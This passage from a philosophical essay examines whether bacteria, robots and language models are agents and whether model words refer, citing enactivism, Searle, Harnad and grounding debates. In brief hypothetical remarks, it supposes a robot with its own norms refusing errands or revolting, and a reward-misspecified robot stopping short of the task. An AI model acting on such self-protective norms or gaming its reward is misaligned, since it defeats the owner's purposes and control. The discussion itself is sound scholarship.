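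The network also makes some things good or bad for the bacterium. Sugar helps it continue, and a poison that damages the membrane does not. The bacterium swims by rotating thin filaments on its surface. It moves in a fairly straight line for a while, then tumbles and sets off in a new direction. It tumbles less often when the sugar concentration is rising, so over time it tends to move toward more sugar. In doing so, the bacterium is the active source of an interaction that helps keep it alive.

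The bacterium does this without knowing where it is. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that it registers only a series of rising and falling intensities, from which it cannot tell how far it has moved. An observer who sees it crossing a dish is adding spatial information that the bacterium doesn't have.

Some bacteria also swim towards chemicals that they can't digest, which weakens the example. The mechanism that controls their swimming can evidently operate whether or not the cell benefits. The table avoids this problem by specifying that the bacterium's swimming depends on its metabolism, but many useful reflexes don't depend on the state of the whole organism. Barandiaran and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet know how to classify these reflexes. They also admit that the modeller often chooses whether to treat something as a condition of an interaction or as just another variable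 in it.

Although they use a living example, they hold that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, likewise notes that the conditions don't mention being alive. A network of habits might also sustain itself, because each time a person acts on a habit, she strengthens it. Barandiaran and Almendros use themselves as an example, since someone who identifies as a philosopher has a reason to write a good paper, and writing papers helps keep her a philosopher. Her norms then come from her way of life as well as from her metabolism.

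### Applying the conditions to language models

Barandiaran and Almendros apply the same conditions to ChatGPT. It fails the first condition because people and machines outside it keep it in existence. The individual is also hard to identify. It could be the text the model is processing, the fixed set of calculations that transforms the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whether it is running a language model or doing almost nothing.

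A language model fails Barandiaran and Almendros's second condition, normativity, because nothing it does puts it at risk. Its training reduces a measure of error that people chose, and reducing that error does nothing to keep the model going. As further evidence, they note that a model can often find mistakes in its earlier output when asked but doesn't notice them otherwise. That evidence is weaker now, since models trained to reason at length often correct themselves partway through an answer without being asked. But the argument about risk doesn't depend on it, because a model can correct its arithmetic without being any better off.

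Barandiaran and Almendros find that language models partly meet the third condition, being the active source of an interaction. A prompt sets the model going, and it then moves passively from token to token, but each token changes the input for the next, so the model partly shapes what it produces next. Memory, planning and tools increase this effect. For example, a model that orders groceries and reads the confirmation changes the conditions under which it continues to work. But Barandiaran and Almendros think this can't make it a genuine agent while it has no individuality or norms of its own.

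They call a language model a language automaton, not merely a complicated calculator. A language automaton is a machine that carries out long sequences of operations on language without supervision. In their terms, an operation is a sequence of events that an outsider can describe as leading to some end state, while an action gets its purpose from the individual who performs it. They use "task" for anything that can be an operation when a machine does it and an action when a person does, such as ordering milk.

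The model's output still resembles purposeful behaviour because the model learned from text by people who had purposes. A shopping plan it produces is structured like one that a person wrote to help someone. Later training keeps the output within limits that people find acceptable. Barandiaran and Almendros compare ChatGPT to a library that talks, and think a conversation with it can be real for the person taking part. The user supplies the sense that somebody is there, much as one might imagine a friend's half of a conversation.

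This description explains why a chatbot can be so useful without being an agent by their standards, but it is less helpful for deciding between theories of agency. "Automaton" and "operation" are defined by the absence of self-made norms, so anyone who doubts that agents need such norms has no reason to prefer those words to "agent" and "action".

### Jaeger's case against algorithms

Jaeger (2023) takes a stricter view in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, arguing that only living matter has agency and that an algorithm can only imitate it, even when it controls a robot. He says a program always acts on behalf of the people who supply its instructions, data and objectives, even if they do so indirectly. He would replace the term "AI agent" with "algorithm".

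His main argument is that cells lack the separation between software and hardware that engineers build into computers so that one machine can run many programs. Genes help produce the enzymes that the cell needs to read and copy those genes. A protein also has to fold into the right shape, which depends on conditions throughout the cell as well as on its genes. A robot's program, by contrast, did not build the camera and gripper that connect it to the shop. Someone added them, along with rules for turning signals into numbers and numbers into movements.

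Jaeger also points out that one can store a program, erase it and reload it indefinitely without affecting how well it works, whereas a bacterium has to spend energy constantly to stay alive. He follows the philosopher Hans Jonas in thinking that this need gives living things a kind of freedom, since nobody else sets that goal for them.

That contrast is real, but Jaeger draws some conclusions from it that don't follow. He says that an algorithm operates in a "small world" in which every problem is well defined and nothing is hidden. But even though a grocery robot's program has a fixed format for camera images, the robot still has to go and look to find out that the milk has moved to shelf 20. He also says that a purely formal system allows no double meanings, though Barandiaran and Almendros report that language models can explain jokes. He could reply that explaining a joke only mimics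 understanding it, but then no performance could count against him, and his argument would rest entirely on the claim that agency requires a self-producing organisation.

Jaeger accepts that a computer could simulate self-production, and researchers have simulated simple versions for decades. But he denies that the simulation would be alive or reproduce everything a living thing can do. He expects that if a laboratory ever produces general intelligence, it will be a biology laboratory. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde are more open to the possibility of machine agents, because they require an agent to have a certain kind of organisation but don't restrict what it can be made of.

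### Does it matter where a norm comes from?

Functionalists think a state is a belief or a goal because of the part it plays in producing behaviour. In Barandiaran and Almendros's example, a person reads that it will rain and takes an umbrella. She has no more direct contact with the rain than a language model that receives the same forecast. The model can't pick up the umbrella, but it could tell her to take it or send a signal to close her car's window. For a functionalist, if an internal state makes a system look for milk, try another shop when the first has none and stop once it has some, that state is the goal of getting milk, whether it came from evolution, an advertisement or an engineer.

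The enactive view is more flexible than this objection suggests. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that norms can come from society, provided that the individual adopts them and is affected in some way by success or failure. An employee who fetches milk for her boss can therefore be acting, even though the boss chose the errand.

A functionalist can ask why anything needs to be at stake. A person on hunger strike is clearly acting, and her refusal to eat brings her body closer to death. Enactivists answer that she is maintaining her identity as someone with certain commitments, and that this involves a different kind of norm from keeping her cells alive. That is reasonable, but once commitments and habits can ground norms, it is harder to explain why a machine's learned tendencies never could. Those tendencies would have to sustain one another through the machine's actions, as habits do.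 A language model with fixed parameters doesn't strengthen its tendencies by acting on them, but a robot that kept learning throughout its working life might. Barandiaran and colleagues themselves suggest that robotics could explore agency at this level.

### Machines with needs of their own

In a 2019 paper on "feeling machines", Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio propose building robots that have something at stake. They observe that people usually define machine intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, without asking whose goals they are. Their robots would have to keep their internal conditions within a safe range, as animals regulate their temperature and blood sugar. The robots would have soft bodies, with sensors throughout the material to detect strain and damage. Designers normally try to make robots tougher, but Man and Damasio want to make them vulnerable,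 hoping that the robot's own condition would become a source of motivation resembling feeling.

A simple version needs only a battery. The robot that learned to fetch milk by reward received a fixed 0.1 points for staying on its charger. An engineer could instead make the reward depend on how much nearer the battery gets to full:

reward = |100 − charge before| − |100 − charge after|

If the battery goes from 30% to 40%, the reward is 70 − 60 = 10. If the battery is already full, staying on the charger earns nothing. A trip that drains the battery from 40% to 25% earns 60 − 75 = −15. The charger's value now varies with the robot's condition, as the value of food varies with hunger.

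Taken literally, the 2009 definition of an agent nearly includes this robot. The charge keeps the computer running, the computer controls the wheels, and the wheels carry the robot to the charger, which restores the charge. Each process depends on another and enables another, and the loop would run down if the robot stopped docking. The robot also regulates its interaction with the environment in a way that keeps the loop going.

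There are still good reasons to hesitate. The loop doesn't produce or repair the battery, the wheels or the computer. If the charge runs out, someone can plug the robot in a week later and it will carry on as before, whereas a starved animal can't be revived. Barandiaran and colleagues add that a subsystem following a fixed norm, regardless of the state of the whole, constrains the system from outside. A rule such as "return to the charger at 20%" fits that description. The reward above is more sensitive to the robot's condition, but its formula is just as fixed.

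The engineer could also reverse the sign of the reward. The robot would then learn to drain its battery, and its reward would be high until it stopped running. The reward it learned to increase is therefore separate from the condition it needs to keep running, and on the enactive view only that condition could give it a norm of its own. Man and Damasio's proposal would link the two more closely, particularly if damage to the robot's material also impaired its ability to sense and respond. But a robot that only detected damage and called a technician would still depend on someone else to maintain it.

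### Whose milk is it?

An ordinary grocery robot fails the enactive test more clearly than the robot that guards its battery. Technicians maintain it, and its owner and manufacturer decide where its boundary lies. It does well on the condition of being an active source, since it can open a fridge door or change its route, and it can make a far wider range of movements than a bacterium. But whether it brings home the milk has no effect on whether it keeps running. If the errand fails, the household goes without milk, so on this view the standard for failure belongs to the household.

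For the same reason, training doesn't make the goal the robot's own. Butlin holds that a history of reward can give a system goals, even ones that conflict with its user's. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a system that only satisfies a function someone else has set is not a proper model of agency. The two accounts describe the robot's behaviour in the same way but differ on whether a standard has to matter to the system that meets it.

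Suppose the owner lets the robot charge only after it has delivered the milk. Delivering milk would help keep the robot running, much as a job helps keep a worker fed. This would give the robot a stake in the errand, but only a little more independence, because the owner made charging depend on delivery and can undo that. The robot would still lack the self-maintaining organisation that makes the worker's need for food her own.

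The robot and its owner might still form an agent together. Tomczyk argues that the enactive approach can identify autonomous agency in nonhuman systems that contain humans, including combinations of people and machines. The owner has needs, the robot extends her ability to meet them, and the milk helps sustain at least one part of the pair. That would be a reason to say that the owner shops by means of the robot, rather than that the robot shops for her.

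Barandiaran and Almendros suggest that a language model's lack of self-made norms may be a safety feature, because a system that can create its own norms can also revolt against other people's. Most households would probably prefer a robot that doesn't have to protect itself. One that did might turn back in heavy rain, and its owner would then have to give it a reason to go out again.

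## What connects the words of an instruction to things in the world?

A robot's camera and gripper might also matter because they connect its words to things in the world. When its owner says "milk", the robot can look at milk and pick some up, whereas a chatbot has only ever dealt with text. Many people would say that the word means something to the robot and nothing to the chatbot, though the American philosopher John Searle thought it meant nothing to either.

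### Searle's room and the robot reply

In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), Searle, who can't read Chinese, imagined himself in a room with Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in slips of Chinese writing, and the rule book tells him which characters to pass back, based only on the shapes of the ones he receives. The rules are so good that a native speaker outside thinks the answers come from another native speaker. If a slip asks for milk, he may reply with an offer to fetch some without knowing that anyone has asked for anything. Havlík (2023) explains in *Meaning and understanding in large language models* that the room simulates an understanding of Chinese but doesn't duplicate it. Searle does everything a computer does when it runs a program and still doesn't understand Chinese, so he concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

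Some critics answered that Searle is only one part of the room, and nobody expects a single part of a brain to understand Chinese. He replied that he could memorise the rule book, do all the work in his head and still not understand Chinese. Others thought the room lacked understanding because it was cut off from the world. According to this "robot reply", a computer that received pictures from a robot's camera and moved the robot's arms and legs would really understand, because its symbols would be connected with what it saw and did.

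Searle responded by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the slips now come from the camera and some of the characters he passes out drive the motors, but he doesn't know this. When a carton is in front of the camera, a slip arrives, he looks up the shapes and passes out others, and an arm closes on the carton. To him, the camera has only supplied more symbols. He also pointed out that anyone who thinks the camera is necessary has given up the claim that running a program is enough.

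Havlík believes that neural networks have weakened Searle's position. Searle doubted that computers could match the brain at tasks such as recognising a face, and networks running on ordinary computers now do so. But the thought experiment assumes from the start that the room's Chinese is perfect, so better performance can't refute it. Havlík also argues that following rules about symbols already involves some minimal meaning, because one has to identify each symbol and its place in the sequence. But Searle could do both with the character for milk without knowing that it has anything to do with milk.

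### The dictionary and the octopus

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made Searle's worry more specific in his 1990 paper "The Symbol Grounding Problem". He asked how the meaning of a system's symbols could belong to the system itself and not just to the people who read them. Suppose someone tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. They look up the word for milk and find a string of characters, then look those up and find more characters. Someone who already spoke another language might make some progress, as codebreakers do with ancient scripts, but someone learning a first language this way would never find out what any of the characters meant.

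Harnad's solution was to connect some words directly to the senses. A system would start with iconic representations, which are internal copies of the patterns that objects produce on its sensors. From these it would form categorical representations, which keep only the features that distinguish one kind of thing from another. He suggested that a neural network could learn these features from examples and corrections. The system could then name the categories and combine the names. Someone who can pick out horses and stripes can recognise the first zebra they see if they have been told that a zebra is a horse with stripes. A robot that could pick out milk and chocolate might likewise learn what "chocolate milk" means without being shown any.

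This is a version of the robot reply, but Harnad thought Searle's answer to that reply didn't apply to it. Searle had assumed that the camera's signals reach the man in the room as symbols to look up. Harnad held that sensing isn't symbol manipulation, so a man who only manipulates symbols can't be doing everything the robot does.

Thirty years later, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar worry to language models in "Climbing towards NLU" (2020). In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it becomes very good at predicting how each person will reply to the other. Then it cuts the cable and answers one of them itself, and it handles small talk well. But when the islander sends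 plans for a coconut catapult and asks it to build one and report back, the octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it can't build the catapult or say how well the design works. Later, the islander faces an angry bear, has only a few sticks, and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has nothing useful to suggest.

Language models now answer questions of this sort plausibly, so it no longer looks safe to predict that a system trained only on text would fail to answer them. But many people would still say that the octopus's messages weren't about coconuts, even if neither islander ever noticed the switch. The octopus also couldn't have built the catapult, even if its advice had been excellent, because it had no arms on the island and no intention to help. That would still be true if its words did refer to coconuts.

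### Five things called grounding

Part of the disagreement comes from using one word for several relations. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), distinguish five.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects a word or internal state with | Grocery example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | The thing it is about | "Milk" picks out milk |
| Sensorimotor | Perceptions and movements | "Milk" goes with the sight of a white liquid and the weight of a full carton |
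| Relational | Other words | "Milk" goes with "dairy", "cow" and "semi-skimmed" |
| Communicative | Another speaker's understanding | The system asks "Oat or cow's?", and from then on it and the user mean the same drink |
| Epistemic | Stored information | "Milk" leads to an entry in the shop's database with a price and a stock level |

Their title refers to the vectors, or lists of numbers, that language models calculate with instead of the hand-written symbols that worried Searle and Harnad. They argue that referential grounding is the fundamental kind. Linking the word "milk" to an image of milk connects one representation with another, but does not explain how the image comes to be about milk. Database entries and networks of related words have the same problem. Two speakers can agree on what they mean by "milk" only if their own thoughts are already about something. Cojocariu (2026),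 in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that referential grounding is the only kind that matters here, but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

By this reasoning, Harnad's solution is incomplete, because something more than resemblance has to determine what an image represents. A camera image of the carton resembles it in some ways, but also resembles every other carton of the same brand and a photograph of one.

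### How a model trained on text might refer to milk

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that some language models meet the requirements for reference without having a camera or a body. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing, and if evolution, learning or training preserved the state because it carries that information.
2. People who deal with milk write about milk. Their writing carries information about it, and a network trained on that writing can pick the information up.
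3. Developers then train chatbots further, to make accurate replies more likely. This preserves internal states that help the network produce accurate replies.
4. Whether a reply about milk is accurate depends on milk, and not only on patterns in text.
5. Some of the network's states therefore have the function of carrying information about milk, and when they help to produce a reply, the reply is about milk too.

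The first step combines two conditions, carrying information and having a history of selection, because neither is enough alone. Smoke carries information about fire, but it doesn't mean fire in the way that the word does, since smoke can't be mistaken. A history of selection makes error possible. For example, some cells in the brain's visual system respond to edges, and evolution preserved them because detecting edges was useful. When an optical illusion makes such a cell respond where there is no edge, the cell fails at its function and can be said to misrepresent what is there. Dretske set similar conditions for action, and Butlin found those too weak. The conditions could still be strong enough for reference, since a system might have words about milk without being able to do anything to get it.

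The second step relies on a comparison with people. Hardly anyone has been near enriched uranium, but people who have only read about it can still talk about it, because a chain of books and teachers connects them to someone who has handled it. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a language model as another link in such a chain.

To illustrate the third step, suppose people compare a model's replies to "Does oat milk contain lactose?" and judge "no" to be more accurate than "yes". Over many such comparisons, training favours states that help distinguish drinks that contain lactose from those that don't. The model may still get some drinks wrong, but Coelho Mollo and Millière say this doesn't matter, because a state can have the function of tracking lactose and perform it badly.

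Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest, more tentatively, that learning to predict text can sometimes be enough to connect words to things. The best evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a small network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on written records of moves in the board game Othello, with no information about the board or the rules. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found patterns in its activity that encoded whether each square was empty or held a disc belonging to the current player or the opponent. When they altered these patterns to switch a disc from one player to the other, the network predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. The network had apparently learned to keep track of the board because doing so helped it predict the next move. But Othello has rigid rules and only 64 squares, while text about groceries is far less orderly, so Coelho Mollo and Millière expect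 this route to reference to work only in limited areas.

### How much of the world gets into text

Even if text carries information about milk, it may carry some kinds better than others. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Qihui Xu and colleagues compared how people and language models rated about 4,400 words. The human ratings came from two existing collections. In one, 829 people had rated words on qualities such as how pleasant, familiar or easy to imagine they were. In the other, some 3,500 people had rated how much they experienced each concept through the senses and through actions with parts of the body, such as the hand or the mouth. Xu and colleagues asked models from OpenAI and Google to make the same ratings.

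The models matched people best on qualities that have little to do with the senses or movement, less well on sensory qualities, and worst on those involving movement. Models also trained on images came closer to people on visual qualities. The models are several generations old, but the pattern makes sense, because people write a lot about whether they like coffee and much less about how they grip the jar.

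This is evidence about sensorimotor grounding, and it doesn't show that text-trained models fail to refer to things. A person born without a sense of smell would probably rate coffee differently from most people, but would still be talking about coffee. The result does matter for robots, because picking things up requires the information that text covers worst.

A close match with people wouldn't establish reference either. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 the red, green and blue values of a few named colours, and it then produced good values for other colours. So the relations among its colour words resemble the relations among colours. But a floor plan drawn for one supermarket fits any branch with the same layout, and it is still a plan of only that one. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a matching structure can contribute to reference, provided causes and history tie it to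 a particular part of the world.

### Why a body might not help

If the argument about text is right, a body isn't necessary for reference. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a body isn't sufficient either, and reply to the octopus with another thought experiment. Suppose millions of people receive a brain implant at birth that records everything they see, hear, feel and do. Engineers then train a network to predict the next few seconds of these recordings from what came before. The network would connect "milk" with the sight of a carton, the cold of the fridge door and the movement of pouring. But it would have learned from other people's dealings with the world, as a language model does. Even with ample sensorimotor grounding, one would still have to explain why the network's states were about milk rather than about patterns in recordings.

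In SayCan, a robot system from 2022, a language model breaks an instruction such as "bring me an apple" into short steps, such as "find an apple" and "pick up the apple", and a separate controller moves the robot. The model receives no further training when the robot succeeds or fails. So if the model's word "apple" didn't refer to apples before engineers connected the model to the robot, it doesn't start to refer to them because an arm in the same system picks one up.

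The case would be different if the robot's successes and failures shaped the network. Coelho Mollo and Millière say this now happens in vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that take in camera images and an instruction and produce robot movements. Training preserves some of the network's states because they help the robot's actions succeed. For example, training might preserve a state that distinguishes a full carton from an empty one because it led to a firmer grip. The body matters here because it affects the training, which is a narrower claim than the robot reply.

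### Objections to reference without contact

Harnad has not accepted this solution. He agrees that people learn many words from other people's descriptions, as with the zebra, but he thinks they can do this only because they have already connected enough other words with their own experience. He thinks a language model has no such words to start from, so the descriptions it reads only link words to more words. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that language models differ substantially from living things because they depend entirely on humans for their connection to the world. But they answer that the question is whether a model's states are about anything at all, and that the states can be about something even if humans supplied the connection.

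Harnad is clearly right if grounding means being able to recognise milk, which a model that takes in only text can't do by sight. It is less clear that he is right about reference. The schoolchild who talks about uranium has direct experience of other metals, but her word seems to refer to uranium because of the chain leading back to a chemist, not because of that experience.

A more damaging problem is that the people who judge a model's replies can reward only what they believe to be accurate. Suppose most of them wrongly believe that brown eggs are more nutritious than white ones. Training then favours internal states that lead the model to say so. Those states could be described as carrying mistaken information about eggs or correct information about what the judges think. When the judges are right, the states match both the facts and the judges' beliefs, so the history of training doesn't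 settle which of the two they are about. Checks that don't depend on anyone's opinion would help. For instance, if the reward depended on whether an order actually arrived, the model couldn't earn it by repeating a mistake the judges share.

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that further training is a fairly marginal procedure. Language models are already impressive before it, Grindrod argued, so it would be odd if this training were what gave their words meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether a system is impressive is a separate matter from whether its states are about anything, since quite simple animals have states that represent their surroundings.

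More strangely, the historical condition makes reference depend on how a model got its parameters. If one model went through both stages of training, and another only learned to predict text but by coincidence ended up with exactly the same parameters, the two would give the same replies to every question. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that some of the first model's states would refer to things while the same states in the second would not. Anyone who thinks meaning depends on what a system can do now will see this as a reason to reject the theory, as with Butlin's replica from the swamp.

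Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on a summary of Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument, asked how their language model differs from an ordinary industrial controller, which engineers also tune until its internal states guide it to the right result. One can accept the comparison and still accept the argument, because the kind of reference they claim doesn't require understanding. A brain cell that responds to edges represents them without understanding anything, and a thermostat might represent temperature in the same way. So Searle could be right that the room doesn't understand Chinese even if some of its symbols refer to milk.

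### Reference as a profile

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that language models could have a derivative kind of reference, inherited from human language. But he thinks the usual picture of a word hooking onto a thing is too simple, even for people. Nobody can inspect such a connection in another person's mind. We judge that someone is talking about Paris because they use the name appropriately, distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas, accept corrections and converse sensibly. Rhee calls the whole structure behind such behaviour a referential profile. It includes descriptions, memories, perceptions, feelings, inferences and social uses.

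A person's profile for milk might include its taste, the fact that it spoils, a childhood dislike of the skin on hot milk, and knowing that a guest who asks for "just milk" wants it in her tea. A language model could acquire the parts that people express in writing, but it would have no memories or perceptions of its own to add. The uneven results that Xu and colleagues found fit this idea of a partial profile better than the idea that a model's words either refer or don't.

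Rhee also objects that a causal chain from milk to text to model doesn't explain how the model uses what it has inherited. He argues that training turns relations among words into numerical relations, which the network spreads over many parameters and reactivates according to context. He cites research that found patterns of activity corresponding to particular entities, though he calls this evidence indirect. This part of his account is important because behaviour in conversation can't settle the matter. Block's imaginary table of stored replies would also distinguish the two cities.

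A model's profile might also divide things up in an unfamiliar way. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that a model tracks features that are useful for prediction but don't correspond to human concepts. For example, its nearest equivalent to "milk" might cover whatever people pour on cereal. Nobody would notice the difference in most conversations, but someone with an almond allergy who asked for milk might be given almond milk.

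### The three links in an instruction

Even if these arguments succeed and "milk" refers to milk in some text-trained models, carrying out an instruction takes more. The system has to connect "milk" with a kind of thing, "the milk" with a particular carton at a particular time, and the request with the state of the world that would satisfy it.

Nearly all the examples in the debate about text-only models concern the first link. Millions of people have written about coconuts, uranium and lactose, and the facts about them don't change from week to week. A network can therefore pick up its connection with them from old text.

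Old text can't connect words to the particular carton on the counter, which may not have existed when training ended. If a user writes "the milk on my counter smells sour", the chatbot's reply can be about that carton because the user's words pick it out. If someone pours the milk away, the chatbot will go on advising about it until the user mentions the change. A tool-using model gets newer information from the shop's stock list, though the list usually identifies only a product, and a warehouse worker chooses the carton. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the model or the whole tool-using loop is what represents things in such a system. For the link to things as they are now, the loop is the more natural answer, since the current stock figure comes through the program and isn't in the model's parameters.

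A robot needs the second link at every moment, because it has to keep track of one carton among several identical ones, even while a passing trolley hides that carton from the camera. If the robot takes milk from another customer's basket, its mistake is about which carton to take, not about what "milk" means.

The third link depends on direction of fit, which is whether something is meant to describe the world or to change it. Training for accuracy at best gives a model states whose function is to describe, but "Get milk" is a request to change something. Coelho Mollo and Millière notice this difference in SayCan, whose language model produces goals rather than statements of fact. They leave open what kind of standard a goal might provide.

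A 2020 experiment by Felix Hill and colleagues shows how training can supply all three links on a small scale. They placed a simulated character in a virtual room with unfamiliar objects. When the character looked at an object, the network controlling it received a line of text such as "This is a dax". The program then shuffled the objects and gave an instruction such as "pick up a dax", with a reward for success. To earn the reward, the network had to connect the new word with a kind of object, find one in its new position, and bring about the result the instruction described. It did this without a physical body, but in an environment it could sense and change.

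The reward also determined what counted as success. In the virtual room, picking up the object was the whole task. If engineers rewarded a grocery robot only for lifting the milk off the shelf, it could lift the right carton and then stop in the aisle without delivering it.

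## Do language models that use software tools act?

A language model that orders groceries may contain the same neural network as a chatbot that can only write a shopping plan. If one system acts and the other doesn't, the difference must come from what engineers have built around the network or from extra training on tasks with tools.

### What engineers add to a chatbot

The main additions are memory, planning, self-review, tools and other models to work with.

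A chatbot without memory has only the current conversation to go on. In 2023 Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave a language model a longer record in Smallville, a simulated town with 25 characters. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, describe how this works. A program writes whatever a character observes into a file, in plain English. The file soon becomes too long for the model to read at every step, so the program scores each entry and passes on only the highest:

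score = recency + importance + relevance

Each term runs from 0 to 1. Recency falls the longer the program goes without using an entry, the model rates the entry's importance, and relevance measures how closely the entry relates to the current situation. Suppose a grocery assistant worked this way, and three weeks ago the user mentioned that her son is allergic to almonds. That entry might score 0.1 + 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.8, while this morning's "hello" scores 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2. The program adds the allergy entry to the model's input, so the model can avoid ordering almond milk.

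The Smallville program also prompted the model to write a plan for each character's day, which the model could revise if something unexpected happened. BDI programs usually took their plans from a library written by programmers, whereas here the model wrote them. The program saved each plan in the file, so it was still affecting the character's behaviour that afternoon. One character started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party and spent its time inviting others and preparing. Park and colleagues report that five of the twelve characters it invited came.

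For self-review, the program prompts the model to check its latest work for mistakes. Voyager, a system that uses GPT-4 to play the computer game Minecraft, has the model check whether it has made an item. If it has, Voyager saves the instructions in a library of skills and can reuse them as a single step in making something more complicated. How useful a review is depends on whether the model checks the basket itself or only its own message about the order.

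Tools let a language model check and change things outside the text. Chai and Railton give the example of a system asked to buy a cinema ticket for a certain evening. Without being told the steps, it might look up showing times, read reviews, consider what the user has liked before and buy the ticket.

Engineers can also divide a job between several models, so that one searches for groceries, another compares prices and a third looks for errors. Each model then has a shorter record to process. Chai and Railton consider it an open question whether such groups can do things that no single model can. One reason for doubt is that copies of the same model may share weaknesses, in which case the third would miss the first one's errors.

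### An online grocery order

OpenAI (2025) described a real version of the grocery errand when it added the delivery company Instacart to ChatGPT that December. An order goes as follows:

1. The user writes something like "Help me shop for apple pie ingredients on Instacart", and ChatGPT opens Instacart's app inside the conversation.
2. She signs in to her Instacart account.
3. The app, with help from OpenAI's models, finds the items at local shops and fills a basket.
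4. She reviews the basket and pays.
5. Instacart finds a person to collect the food from the shop and deliver it.

The software chooses the flour and the apples, but the user pays for them and another person fetches them. Instant Checkout, which let people buy many other products inside ChatGPT, also left the last step to the user, who tapped "Buy" and then confirmed the order, address and payment, according to OpenAI.

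Few people wanted to buy things inside ChatGPT. According to Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout*, a Walmart executive said that people were three times less likely to buy an item there than when they had to click through to a website. He thought some of them feared that five items would arrive in five separate boxes. In March 2026 OpenAI let merchants go back to using their own checkouts. OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) instead presents the chatbot as a way to figure out what to buy. The trade newsletter Shopifreaks reported in *OpenAI Pivots From Instant Checkout to an App-Based Shopping Model Inside ChatGPT* (2026) that Instacart was then the only company whose ChatGPT app still supported direct checkout.

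Modern Retail's *Instacart launches custom AI assistants for retailers, and its own* notes that by September 2026 Instacart also worked with the chatbot Claude. By then it also had its own assistant, Clementine. When a user asks Clementine to buy the usual things, it makes a list from previous orders, and the user adds the list to her basket and pays. Engadget's *Instacart now has its own AI assistant called Clementine* advises people to review the list first, because these orders typically come to more than Instacart's average of $115, so Clementine may be helping Instacart sell as well as helping households shop.

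### Action through other people's hands

When a model orders flour through a software tool, the fact that somebody else takes the flour off the shelf doesn't stop the model from acting, just as it doesn't stop a customer who orders by phone. Davidson thought that people only ever move their bodies, and that the rest is up to nature. On his view, speaking into a phone and reaching for a shelf are both bodily movements that we describe by their results.

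However, H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré pointed out in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that when a person freely decides to do something, we usually treat it as that person's act and don't trace it back to anyone who acted earlier. If the user reads a chatbot's shopping plan and decides to follow it, the shopping is her act. The person collecting an Instacart order also acts freely, but he is filling an order that someone placed, so we still have to ask who placed it.

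In the Instacart case the user placed the order, since nothing would have happened without her approval. The model was like an assistant who fills in an order form for a manager to sign. The assistant has done something, such as choosing plain flour over self-raising, even though the form has no effect until the manager signs it. If the household also let the model pay, the model would be placing the order, though on the household's behalf.

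It also matters whether the model receives the results of its actions. Chai and Railton discuss smart glasses that monitor the wearer as she does a job and tell her what to do next. She does all the physical work, but the system sees what she has done and adapts its instructions, and Chai and Railton count this as a situated kind of agency. Similarly, a model that has filled a grocery basket can choose pears if it receives the shopper's message that the apples have sold out, but if the message goes only to the customer, the model has no further part in the order.

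### Dung's five dimensions

Dung describes agency as a position on five dimensions, most of which have a minimal and a more demanding level, so he would not try to answer the question with a single yes or no. The table applies these dimensions to a chatbot that can only reply and to a tool-using model that orders groceries.

| Dimension | What it involves | Chatbot | Tool-using model |
|---|---|---|---|
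| Goal-directedness | Aiming for a certain state in varied situations, despite disturbances | Minimal; one can predict it by supposing that it aims to continue text accurately | Clearer; it looks for another brand when the eggs sell out |
| Autonomy | Starting its own behaviour and, at a higher level, relying on what it has learned about the world | None; it waits for each message | Some; it continues for many steps after one request |
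| Efficacy | Affecting the world without someone else stepping in | None; the user does the shopping | Low; it changes a basket or an order while a person supervises |
| Planning | Making decisions that depend on one another over time, using learned links between means and ends | Mostly confined to its own text | Present, if training rewarded the results of long tasks |
| Acting for reasons | Having beliefs, and being able to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or reject them | Disputed | Disputed, though its stored goals and records give more to go on |

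Dung holds that a system with no goal-directedness isn't an agent, because its other abilities would serve no purpose. A robot that chose its movements at random could start moving by itself and knock things over, but it wouldn't be pursuing a goal. Apart from this requirement, the dimensions can vary independently. One system has more agency overall than another only if it scores at least as high on all five dimensions and higher on at least one. According to the table, the tool-using model has more agency than the chatbot. But the model and a bacterium can't be ranked, because the bacterium starts its own movements and needs no supervisor, yet can't plan. Barandiaran and Almendros would rate the model's agency lower, since they think it has no norms of its own.

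Parts of Dung's 2024 paper describe an earlier generation of products. He wrote that ChatGPT starts only when prompted, that unaugmented language models only output text, and that a particular chatbot may be unable to carry anything over from one conversation to the next. ChatGPT and its competitors have since gained web search, memory across conversations and scheduled tasks, so the chatbot in the table is now a simplified case.

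Dung counts a game-playing program as minimally autonomous even though somebody has to launch it. A model that works for hours after one request seems to qualify on the same grounds, so the case for its autonomy doesn't depend on its having a schedule, which an alarm clock has too. The model falls well short of his higher level, which he illustrates with a cat, because cats gain new preferences as they live. A model that shops for groceries may learn where the cheap eggs are without its preferences changing.

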